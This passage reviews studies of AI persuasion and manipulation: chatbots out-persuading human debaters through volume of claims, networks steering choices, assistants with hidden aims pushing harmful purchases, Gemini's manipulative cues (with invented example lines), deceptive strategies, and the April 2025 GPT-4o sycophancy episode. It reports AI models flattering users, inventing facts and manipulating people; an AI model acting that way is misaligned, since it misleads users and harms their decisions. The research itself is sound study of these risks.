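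The reward model's results are another reason for caution. The reward model made the open chatbots 2.32 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. The rest must have come from something else the reward model selected for, unless each claim increased persuasion far more in those conversations than in the average one.

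Stronger evidence that facts matter comes from comparing chatbots that could use facts with chatbots told to avoid them. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had chatbots argue for one of two leading candidates. On a 100-point scale between the Canadian candidates, people who heard the case for the Conservative Pierre Poilievre ended up 10.0 points closer to him than people who heard the case for the Liberal Mark Carney. When the researchers told the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, this gap shrank to 4.2 points. In Poland it shrank from 9.9 points to 2.2.

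The researchers assigned this ban at random, so it must have caused the loss. Part of the loss may have come from the ban making the chatbots argue badly in other ways, as most people would if they had to defend a candidate without mentioning anything the candidate had done. The gaps look larger than they would in the British experiments because they measure the distance between two groups that the chatbots pushed in opposite directions. If both groups moved equally, each moved by about 5 points in the ordinary Canadian conversations.

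### The fall in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also used another AI model with web search to check the claims for accuracy. It rated 81% of them as more accurate than inaccurate, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. But the changes that made chatbots more persuasive usually made them less accurate.

When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. If it made 25 claims when told to use information and 10 otherwise, a listener would hear about twice as many accurate claims (16 instead of 8) but more than four times as many inaccurate ones (9 or 10 instead of 2).

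The reward model lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, while imitating successful conversations, which hardly improved persuasion, raised it by 4.9 points. Newer models weren't reliably more accurate. GPT-4.5 made inaccurate claims more often than GPT-3.5, which was over two years older. The most persuasive combinations of model, instruction, tuning and personal data moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Chatbots using these combinations made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all combinations.

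These figures could mean that lying makes a model more persuasive, so the researchers tested this by telling one large Llama model to use made-up information. It was 0.73 points less persuasive than the same model given the ordinary information instruction, a difference that could be due to chance. But the test was weak, because the new instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

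In a broader comparison, too, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. Inaccuracy may therefore be a by-product of making a chatbot produce more claims than it can get right. That fits the conspiracy experiments, where more false claims didn't clearly make a chatbot more convincing.

Lin and colleagues found that chatbots told to stick to the facts still made more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates than for left-leaning ones in the United States, Canada and Poland. Twelve other models showed the same pattern when the researchers had them answer American voters' opening messages. Because an AI model had judged the accuracy, the researchers asked a politically balanced group of 801 Americans to review 80 of its verdicts. On average, the group agreed with every one. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*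 (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) suggests that the gap reflects imbalances in what the models "know". If so, a campaign could spread falsehoods without instructing its chatbot to do so.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

If chatbots persuade by supplying information, they should beat even very good human persuaders, who can't recall and type facts nearly as fast. The second British project, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. Participants exchanged messages with a partner without knowing whether it was a person or an AI. The chatbots, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were given the instruction that had worked best in the first project, which was to use information.

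The researchers recruited skilled human persuaders and encouraged them to do well. They found 87 talented amateurs through a three-week tournament in which 1,154 people competed to change strangers' minds. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy issues that everyone argued about, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The third group was 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each in their careers.

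| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with a chatbot, while 24% to 34% did after talking with a human, depending on the group of persuaders. Averages could hide a few very persuasive individuals, so the researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect in the first two experiments. The best, a debater, moved opinions by an estimated 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the chatbots.

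The contest did suit the chatbots in some ways. Everyone typed, while canvassers normally work face to face and can see when someone is losing interest. The humans couldn't paste in prepared text or start writing before their partner had replied. They were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, and a friend or a family doctor might have done better.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the chatbots

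Chess players have improved by studying computers that beat them, so the researchers invited 43 of the debaters back for eight hours of coaching. The debaters could talk with the AI, read its instructions, and see how much each of their own conversations had changed the other person's view. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

The debaters learned to argue more like the chatbots. They wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims. Their effect rose by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance, and the chatbots still beat them by 4.1 points.

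The debaters had averaged 54 words a message and taken about 95 seconds to write each one, while the chatbots wrote 294 words in under a second. The researchers also limited one group of chatbots to about 51 words a message and made them wait about 92 seconds to reply. This group's estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a range of about 1.7 points either way.

Under these limits the chatbots made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37. People's ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings of how much people enjoyed the conversation and felt understood fell by about half as much. The conversations had just as many turns as before, so keeping people talking longer doesn't explain why the unrestricted chatbots were more persuasive.

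This is good evidence that the chatbots' lead depends on how much they can write in the time. It is weaker evidence that the lead comes from the number of claims, because the researchers limited length and speed together, and either could affect persuasion on its own. In a direct comparison, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. Across 13 groups of humans and chatbots, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

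Even so, the debaters don't fit the pattern perfectly. After coaching, they made 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% rise, but their total was still below five. They did as well as a slowed-down chatbot that made twelve. Either they chose better claims or they had some other strength that the count doesn't measure.

Extra claims also seem to matter less as they accumulate. The unrestricted chatbots made 25 more claims than the slowed ones and were 4.2 points more persuasive, or 0.17 points per extra claim. The first project's figure was 0.30, in conversations that usually contained far fewer claims. A campaign that doubled its chatbot's output from 37 claims to 74 would therefore probably gain much less than the 11 points (37 × 0.30) that the first project's figure implies.

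The results also cast doubt on the quiz experiment's explanation that Claude succeeded partly by using words that express certainty, such as "completely". In the British conversations, the chatbots used fewer such words than the humans did, and adjusting for this didn't reduce their lead.

### Why more claims might persuade

Whether this counts as exploiting a bias depends on how the claims affect the listener. The researchers name several possibilities and say they can't tell from their data which is correct.

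People may simply be learning from the chatbots' claims. Someone who hears that a policy cut waiting times in two countries has a reason to think better of it, and a third country adds a little more. If so, claims should have the most effect on people who know least, and there are signs of this. The chatbots' lead over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Lin and colleagues found a much larger contrast in the United States. Chatbots arguing for opposite sides left voters only 2.9 points apart on the choice between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, but left people without strong opinions 22.7 points apart on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Voters had probably heard much less about the proposal than about Trump.

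Another possibility is that making more claims gives the chatbot a better chance of including the argument that matters to a particular person. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of changing a listener's mind. The chance that at least one of n claims does so is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% for 10 claims, 72% for 25 and 85% for 37. This would explain why each extra claim adds less. But if people differed so much in what persuades them, knowing their age, party and reasons for their views should have helped the chatbot find the right argument sooner, yet personal data hardly helped. The explanation could still be right if such details are a poor guide to which argument will work.

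A less flattering explanation is that people treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. They can do this without weighing any of the claims, so a persuader could exploit the shortcut by adding padding. Long, instant replies might also leave people too little time to think of objections. If either explanation is right, the effects should fade quickly, because opinions formed without much thought tend not to last. The chatbots' effects did fade, but no faster than those of the human persuaders, whose shorter, slower messages left people more time to think of objections.

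A direct test would add true but irrelevant claims, such as twenty facts about the history of reservoirs in a case for building one. These facts should make people keener to build it if they are counting arguments, but not if learning explains the effect. Until somebody runs such a test, the evidence slightly favours learning, but counting arguments could still play a large role.

People can learn false things in this sense as easily as true ones. A woman who changes her mind because of a statistic the chatbot invented may have reasoned well from what she heard. Her judgement isn't biased, but the chatbot has misled her, so by the definitions used earlier this isn't rational persuasion.

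### Signatures and donations

Facts gave the AI an advantage in changing opinions, but not in getting people to act. In the petition experiments, conversations with an AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. Hackenburg and colleagues also asked participants how much they had learned. Across conditions, reported learning had a correlation of 0.87 with opinion change, but its correlation with the effect on signing was −0.15, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

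Their second study compared eight strategies. Telling the chatbot to give facts about the issue worked best for changing opinions and worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and starting with a small request and building up to a larger one raised it by 20.6. A chatbot that could choose among all the techniques raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

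Some of these techniques come closer to exploiting a bias than a list of facts does. The step-by-step approach, for instance, can appeal to people's wish to be consistent, whatever the merits of the petition. But the best and worst strategies differed by only 7.5 points, so most of the effect came from having a conversation at all. Most of the extra signatures came from supporters, who may have needed prompting to sign more than they needed reasons.

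The second British project tested whether AI could also beat canvassers at raising money. At the end of the conversation, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. It raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a chat about something else, while the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. People who talked with Claude were somewhat more likely to donate, and those who donated gave more.

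Giving a few pence from a bonus is a much smaller commitment than setting up a monthly direct debit. The instructions also combined facts with a practical reason to act, so this success doesn't contradict the petition results, where general facts about the issue worked least well.

### What remains months later

In the first project, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect in Lin and colleagues' American experiment also remained after a month. In September 2026, researchers on the second British project contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people re-rated the issues they had discussed 5 to 10 months earlier.

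| | Right after the conversation (points) | 5 to 10 months later (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 |

The AI had lost about six-sevenths of its effect. The remaining effect was small but probably real, with a range from 0.4 to 3.3 points, whereas the humans' was indistinguishable from zero. Because some of the AI's effect lasted for months, it is unlikely that people had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. The effect on donations was no longer detectable for either the AI or the canvassers when people received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later.

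Timing would therefore matter a great deal to a campaign. A conversation on the eve of an election could have nearly its full effect, while one held the previous winter might have almost none unless the campaign repeated it. The researchers didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. People would also have to agree to talk, and participants in these experiments were paid and discussed politics for a median of 14 minutes. Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of hidden persuasion in ordinary use had little effect. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the first British project and on Lin and colleagues' work, describes AI as effectively "although not extraordinarily" persuasive, which seems fair given how large the effects were and how soon they faded.

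### Is persuasion by facts good news?

In the British experiments, the chatbots changed opponents' views more than anyone else's, and did so best with evidence. These results count against the expectation of many researchers that facts would fail in politics because people would reject whatever threatened their party or group. On that view, a persuader should appeal to identity and values instead. Vargiu and Nai draw the hopeful lesson that "civility and facts still matter", at least when a machine delivers them. If they are right, persuasive AI could leave voters better informed, and a small charity could afford an advocate as good as a large company's.

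The hope depends on the facts being true, and participants in the second British project were very bad at judging whether they were. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were as closely linked as accurate ones to participants feeling they had learned a lot, and about as closely linked to them changing their minds. A persuader who invents figures would therefore lose almost no trust or influence with the listener. Whether people hear the truth depends mainly on whoever trains and instructs the chatbot.

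Accurate claims can also mislead if the chatbot leaves out everything on the other side. Every chatbot in these experiments was instructed to argue for one position, and nobody argued against it. Someone who hears 37 claims for a policy and none against it learns more facts but may end up with a worse idea of whether the policy is wise. Few people can absorb 37 claims in a quarter of an hour and work out which ones matter.

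How bad this is depends on what the chatbot replaces. Human campaigners also select facts and exaggerate, and in the second project some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. A voter may be better off with a fairly accurate chatbot than with a misleading leaflet, even if the chatbot is one-sided, but probably not if it replaces a careful newspaper article.

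## Systems built to exploit biases in decisions

The British chatbots changed opinions most when instructed to use facts and evidence. Other researchers have instead built systems to exploit weaknesses in how people decide. If exploiting those weaknesses is the easiest way to influence someone, such systems should clearly outperform ones that just argue.

### Steering choices without arguments

The earliest of these systems influenced people through rewards, without using words. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020), people repeatedly chose between two squares, on the left and right of a screen. Each choice produced either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, a program decided whether each square would pay. Its goal was to make people prefer one of the squares, the target.

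The program had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so it couldn't put every reward on the target. Someone who always chose the same square would have earned 25 cents, whichever square it was.

Training the program on real people would have taken far too many games, so the researchers worked in three steps:

1. They trained a neural network to imitate people, using records of 484 players of an ordinary version of the game. Given a player's choices and rewards so far, it predicted the next choice.
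2. They trained a second network by trial and error to steer the first. It scored a point each time the imitation player chose the target.
3. They tried the second network on 157 real people. The imitation network followed each person's choices, which let the second network estimate what that person would do next.

People chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% the researchers would expect without steering. The imitation player had chosen it 76% of the time.

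It worked because players saw only whether the square they had chosen had a reward. Suppose a shorter game has three rewards on each square, and the left square is the target. A player tries the right square first and gets nothing, then tries the left one twice and wins both times. The program predicts that she will stay on the left, so it puts all three of the right square's rewards in rounds four, five and six. She does stay, and wins once more, in round six. She has now won three times in five tries on the left and lost her only try on the right, although both squares had three rewards.

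It is debatable whether this exploits a bias. The player draws a sensible conclusion from what she sees, but the program controls what she sees to mislead her. In simulations, the program also exploited habits. Some imitation players tended to return to the target after one unrewarded try at the other square, so the program put a reward on the other square just as they left it. Dezfouli and colleagues think their system found something like a general version of the known cognitive biases, but they left that connection to future research.

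The program depended on a good model of people. When the researchers trained a version to steer a standard learning algorithm and then tested it on the imitation human, it got only 58%.

The same method worked in two other games. In one, people had to press a key for a common shape and not press it for a rare one. The program could change only when the rare shapes appeared, yet people made 11.7 errors on average instead of 9.5. In the other game, people decided how much money to entrust to the program, which could share the profits or keep them. A version designed to earn as much as possible began with generous repayments, cut them once people trusted it, and repaid nothing in the last round. Another version, designed to equalize both sides' earnings, narrowed the gap between them.

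This work is dated, since it came two years before ChatGPT and used very small networks. But the reward model in the British experiments also worked by predicting people's reactions. It did so for only one reply at a time, while the 2020 program planned over a whole game.

*Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, is a more direct successor. They modelled people's behaviour in the two-square game and the key-pressing game with a network of only four units, small enough for researchers to see how it works. They found that the steering program influenced successive choices and also changed the preference people drifted back to when their choices went unrewarded.

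About 36% of people resisted the steering, and they had little preference either way beforehand. George and colleagues propose that auditors fit such a model to the records of an app's users and look for unnatural drift. The model can also estimate in advance who is easy to steer, which would be just as useful to a company that wanted to steer them.

### A hidden aim, with and without tactics

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether psychological tactics help a chatbot influence people in conversation, where they can ask questions and object. The researchers gave each of 233 people one of three assistants, all based on GPT-4o. One was neutral and tried to help. Another secretly aimed to steer the person towards a particular bad option. The third had the same aim and a list of established tactics, such as flattery,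 false urgency and guilt trips.

About half the participants dealt with purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and the rest with emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. For the purchases, the harmful options were a suspiciously cheap product with hardly any reviews, one that cost more than the budget, and one with a low price but a subscription that made it expensive later. Participants rated the options before and after talking with the assistant for at least ten turns.

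| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option (purchases) | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option (emotional) | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Favoured the good option at the end (purchases) | 48.4% | 14.9% | 15.8% |
| Favoured the good option at the end (emotional) | 65.8% | 36.9% | 39.8% |

The hidden aim had a large effect, and adding the list of tactics had no detectable further effect. The neutral assistant's first figure is 35.8% in the paper's abstract but 28.3% in the detailed results, though the difference would be large either way.

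Each of the two manipulative groups had 114 purchase decisions, so by a rough calculation the tactics could have added about 10 percentage points without the experiment detecting it. The list might therefore help a little.

A more serious problem is that the assistant without the list was also trying to manipulate people. Its instructions were to consider the person's beliefs, emotions, and the weaknesses that go with their personality before choosing an approach. All three assistants had the results of a short personality test. So the experiment shows that a model already looking for weaknesses gains little from a list of ways to exploit them, but not that an assistant limited to fair arguments would have done as well.

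The assistant with the list rarely used high-pressure tactics. On purchases, about 30% of its replies tried to create pleasant associations, such as by telling people how happy the product would make them, and another 23% diverted the conversation. Only 3% used false urgency and 2.4% used guilt. On emotional problems, it used guilt about twice as often and pleasant associations in 46% of replies.

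Most people found the manipulative assistants helpful. When the researchers asked for general comments on the purchase conversations, 13% of people who talked with the hidden-aim assistant mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% of those whose assistant also had the list. That difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the tactics may make people suspicious and so lose some of their effect.

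Sabour and colleagues found that an assistant with a hidden aim increased switching to harmful options by 33 points for purchases and 30 for emotional problems, compared with a neutral assistant. They conclude that people are easier to manipulate over money, but even with the neutral assistant, people switched to harmful options more often for purchases than for emotional problems. The purchases were also imaginary and made for a fictional customer, so people had less reason to be careful than if they were spending their own money.

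### What Gemini did when it had only a goal

Akbulut and colleagues ran a much larger test with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They measured how often the model manipulates (propensity) and how well this works (efficacy). For propensity, they looked for eight manipulative cues in the model's replies. The invented examples below show how a chatbot might use these cues to persuade people to support face-recognition cameras for the police.

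| Cue | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerating a danger or inventing one | "No child in your town is safe without these." |
| Appeal to guilt | Making the person feel that they are doing wrong | "Could you face the next victim's mother?" |
| Othering and maligning | Turning people against a group, or blaming it unfairly | "Only criminals and their friends object." |
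| Doubt in one's environment | Undermining trust in other people, the media or institutions | "The newspapers are hiding this from you." |
| Doubt in one's perception | Undermining trust in one's own memory or judgement | "You must be remembering that wrongly." |
| False promise | Offering a reward that is very unlikely to come | "Your insurance will halve by Christmas." |
| Social conformity pressure | Pushing the person to follow a group | "Everyone on your street has signed." |
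| False urgency or scarcity | Inventing a deadline or a shortage | "You have to decide tonight." |

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three conditions. In the first, they gave Gemini a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it to use manipulative cues. In the second, they gave it the goal without telling it to use the cues, and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone. In the third, people turned over cards that favoured one side instead of talking with an AI.

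In the policy conversations, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained at least one cue when it had instructions to use cues, and 8.8% did when it had only the goal. The most common cues were fear, guilt and maligning.

A rate per reply understates how many people encountered a cue, because every conversation had at least five replies. If cues appeared independently, 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one cue at the lower rate (1 − 0.912⁵) and 84% would at the higher rate. Cues probably cluster in some conversations, which would lower both figures, but many people in the goal-only group must have encountered some manipulation too.

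An AI model did the counting. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but matched laypeople's labels only 57% of the time on harder ones. Experts' labels matched the AI's slightly better than they matched the laypeople's, but neither match was good. The rates are rough because people often disagree about where a fair warning becomes an appeal to fear.

### Whether more manipulation worked better

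The next table shows how many people changed sides after starting on the opposite side from the chatbot or the cards.

| | Cards only | Gemini with a goal | Gemini with a goal and instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the policy conversations, the instructions more than tripled the rate of cues but raised the share of people who changed sides by only 3 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Akbulut and colleagues also measured whether people became surer of a view they already held, took a step such as signing a petition, or gave up some of their bonus. They compared the two versions of Gemini on all four outcomes in each of three subjects, and only three of the twelve comparisons showed a reliable difference.

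All three favoured the version instructed to manipulate, and its results were at least as high in the other nine. The twelve comparisons involve many of the same people, so they aren't independent. Still, the pattern suggests that the instructions gave Gemini a small advantage, though much smaller than the difference in cues would lead one to expect.

The goal-only version was also told not to deceive anyone, so the two versions differed in more than the cues. That matters most in health, where the gap was largest. People there rated the goal-only version's knowledge 2.8 out of 5, compared with more than 4 in the other subjects, and found it very repetitive. The researchers suspect that Gemini's health safeguards made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. The version told to manipulate seemed somewhat more knowledgeable, so people may have been responding to a better conversation.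 Nobody counted the cues in the health or finance conversations, so the experiment can't show whether manipulation caused the gain.

Akbulut and colleagues also compared policy conversations with and without particular cues. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in the direction Gemini argued for, while maligning a group and casting doubt on other sources of information were associated with more change in belief. This doesn't show that guilt trips backfire, because a chatbot may turn to guilt after someone refuses to budge. Maligning may also be easier on topics where people are more open to persuasion. Researchers would have to assign individual cues at random to find out whether the cues caused these differences.

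These correlations are also uncertain. The researchers tested many of them without correcting for the number of tests, which makes it more likely that some arose by chance. They had to revise the results after finding an error in how they filtered the data.

People didn't seem to mind the manipulation much. In the policy conversations, they rated the two versions equally helpful, at about 4.2 out of 5, but found the version instructed to manipulate slightly less balanced (3.5 compared with 3.7).

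### Differences between subjects and countries

Gemini's advantage over the cards was largest in finance, where people divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. About 61% of those who had talked with Gemini staked a real bonus of about a dollar on their choice, compared with 52% of those who had only seen cards. A conversation may help more with an unfamiliar technical choice than with a policy people already have views on.

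The comparison between subjects depends partly on the cards. In health, people chose between two supplements, and the cards showed invented reviews from ordinary users, such as "I was out cold in 15 minutes!" for a sleeping tablet. Such reviews are an old way of using people's tendency to follow others. These cards made 46% of people change sides, more than the cards in the other subjects did. Gemini with only a goal did no better than the reviews, and was worse at strengthening preferences that people already had.

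People in India differed reliably from people in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and Americans differed from each other in 5 of 12. Indians were more likely to act or give up money in the policy and health studies, even though fewer of them became surer of their views.

These comparisons combined all three conditions, including the people who saw only cards, so they can't show that Indians are easier for an AI to manipulate. They show only that Indians signed and donated more often overall, which might reflect different habits or how much the bonus was worth to them. They still support the researchers' advice to test a system in every country where people will use it, because a result from Britain could be badly wrong elsewhere.

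The researchers invented the funds, the supplements and the campaign groups that people could donate to. This was sensible, since no one could lose savings or take a harmful pill, but it also removed much of what normally protects people. Nobody had a friend who had tried the supplement, and people in the policy study couldn't look up the groups because they couldn't leave the browser window. Someone who risks a dollar also has little reason to resist, and choosing the risky fund isn't necessarily a mistake. The experiment therefore measures how easily Gemini can influence people when little is at stake, and the effect could be larger or smaller when somebody's pension is involved.

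### Which kinds of deception worked

It matters whether a chatbot can manipulate people better by stirring up emotions or by faking evidence. In *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested eight deceptive strategies separately with 602 people. Each person read ten messages of 250 to 300 words on subjects such as lab-grown meat, half agreeing with their existing view and half opposing it. Eight groups each read messages that used a single strategy, a control group read messages that used only real facts, and another group read messages that mixed three of the strategies.

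In the paper, only two strategies reliably beat real facts when the messages opposed people's views. One was to invent evidence or select it misleadingly, which moved people in the intended direction 70% of the time. The other, which succeeded 57% of the time, was to exploit uncertainty, for example by dismissing the drawbacks of a ban on petrol cars as speculation and leaving opponents to prove otherwise. The paper reports no such advantage for emotional appeals, pressure to follow the majority, slanted framing or fake expert endorsements.

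Faking evidence exploits ignorance more than a bias, and people who knew more about a subject were less affected by both successful strategies. Exploiting uncertainty is closer to exploiting a bias, because it relies on people treating a lack of proof for one side as support for the other. People who did better on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, which measure whether someone checks a first impression, were better at resisting slanted framing and changes of subject.

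The researchers also asked ten people to think aloud as they read. Some were persuaded even though they doubted the numbers. One thought a statistic was absurdly high but still thought the story was possible without it. Another moved from firmly opposing a ban on petrol cars to neutral, despite not knowing whether the figures were real. This limits what fact-checking can do, since correcting a figure the reader already disbelieves would leave the story intact.

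The result seems to conflict with the British experiments, where telling a chatbot to make up information didn't make it more persuasive. But those instructions barely increased the share of false claims. Length may also matter, because a writer with 300 words gains more from inventing one perfect statistic than a chatbot that can make dozens of claims and already has plenty of real ones.

Yeo and colleagues' ranking of the strategies is tentative. Each group had only about 60 people, and one model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote a single message for each combination of strategy, topic and side. Claude may be better at inventing studies than at writing moving appeals. The researchers also chose topics on which many people had no firm opinion, so the invented facts met little resistance.

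### Exploiting biases compared with arguing

In most of these tests, chatbots given only a goal did nearly as well as chatbots given a goal and a set of tactics. The earlier finding on conspiracy beliefs was that chatbots lose most of their effect when they stop using evidence. Together, these results make it unlikely that targeting biases would give chatbots much more influence in conversation.

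One explanation is that most of the persuasive effect comes from arguments and information, and tactics add little. Another is that a capable model with a goal finds the useful tactics without being told to use them. The cues in 8.8% of the goal-only replies show that Gemini did this to some extent. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to compare a chatbot successfully restricted to fair arguments with one free to manipulate, and both would have to give equally accurate and detailed information. None of these experiments made that comparison.

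Biases may matter more when a system controls what people experience and doesn't have to convince them. The two-square program could hide rewards and learn from dozens of quick choices, and its players had no argument to examine. An app that decides what to show someone and when to reward them is in a similar position. A chatbot that also runs a shop or a news feed could combine that control with conversation. None of these experiments tested that combination.

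These results suggest that developers need to test their models for more than manipulative cues. Counting cues measures the process harm described earlier, but judged by the count alone, the goal-only Gemini would seem more than three times as safe, even though it changed almost as many minds about policy. Sabour and colleagues' hidden-aim assistant caused harm without being given a list of tactics, so testers also need to find out whose interests a chatbot is serving.

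## Human approval as the test: the GPT-4o update and AI debate

A chatbot can also learn to exploit people's weaknesses without being given a hidden aim. This can happen whenever a developer trains it on human approval, because people sometimes approve of things for bad reasons. One result is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In April 2025, OpenAI released a very sycophantic version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days.

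### The GPT-4o update

After a language model has learned to write, OpenAI trains it further by scoring its replies and making replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update to GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

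Adding a new signal can change which reply scores highest, even if the old signals stay in place. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan, and the model drafts one candid reply and one flattering one. The scores below are invented.

| | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total if thumbs count for 20% | Total if thumbs count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid reply | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
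| Flattering reply | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Moving from the lower weight to the higher one makes training favour flattery over candour, even though the main signal still scores the candid reply higher and nobody asked for flattery.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained of absurd praise. One wrote in a post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that the model called people brilliant, visionary and even divine, and added, "That's not refinement. That's manipulation." Some replies were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that when a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, ChatGPT supplied them.

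The forum user's word is defensible. OpenAI didn't intend the flattery, but El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation doesn't require intent, and unearned praise misrepresents the facts in a way that makes it harder for people to make good decisions.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

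Before release, OpenAI's standard tests of the update's behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to trust the users' approval over the testers' impressions. The user trial was very unlikely to catch the problem, because a model that has learned to win approval will do well in a test of approval, and the trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down data that had helped cause the sycophancy.

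OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, on 2 May, was more detailed and more tentative. It said that several changes that had each looked good alone had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data had probably added to the shift. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of the model with and without each change, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs data contributed.

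The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. It also said it hadn't fully recognised how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

### What flattery does to people's judgement

When someone asks for advice about a quarrel, there is no reference answer to check the reply against, and the only person who can rate it is one of the parties. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied how models respond in this situation and how their responses affect the people they advise.

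The researchers first gave 11 models three sets of messages. One set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average. Another set contained statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature, and the models endorsed the user's behaviour in 47% of them. The third set contained general requests for advice, and the models endorsed what the user had done or planned 48% more than humans did.

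The paper's headline figure is that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans". This seems to mean percentage points, since 49 is about the average of 48, 51 and 47. If so, models endorsed the user in nearly 90% of the general advice cases where they took a clear side, compared with 39% for humans. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that the models date from 2025 or before, so these rates may not hold for current models.

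The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit conflict and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. Half got a version instructed to treat their actions as justified, and half got one that treated them as unjustified. The table shows how much the flattering version changed average ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with the critical one.

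| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote a message to the other person in the imagined quarrel, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

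These differences can't show how much harm flattery does by itself, because nobody in the experiments got a balanced reply. The one-point gap in the third experiment could, for example, come from the flatterer raising people's belief that they were right by half a point and the critic lowering it by half a point. The researchers left out a neutral version because readers tended to take neutral replies as agreement. In the third experiment it was also unclear who had been at fault, so some people may have had good reason not to apologise. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of bad judgement, since outsiders had agreed about who was wrong.

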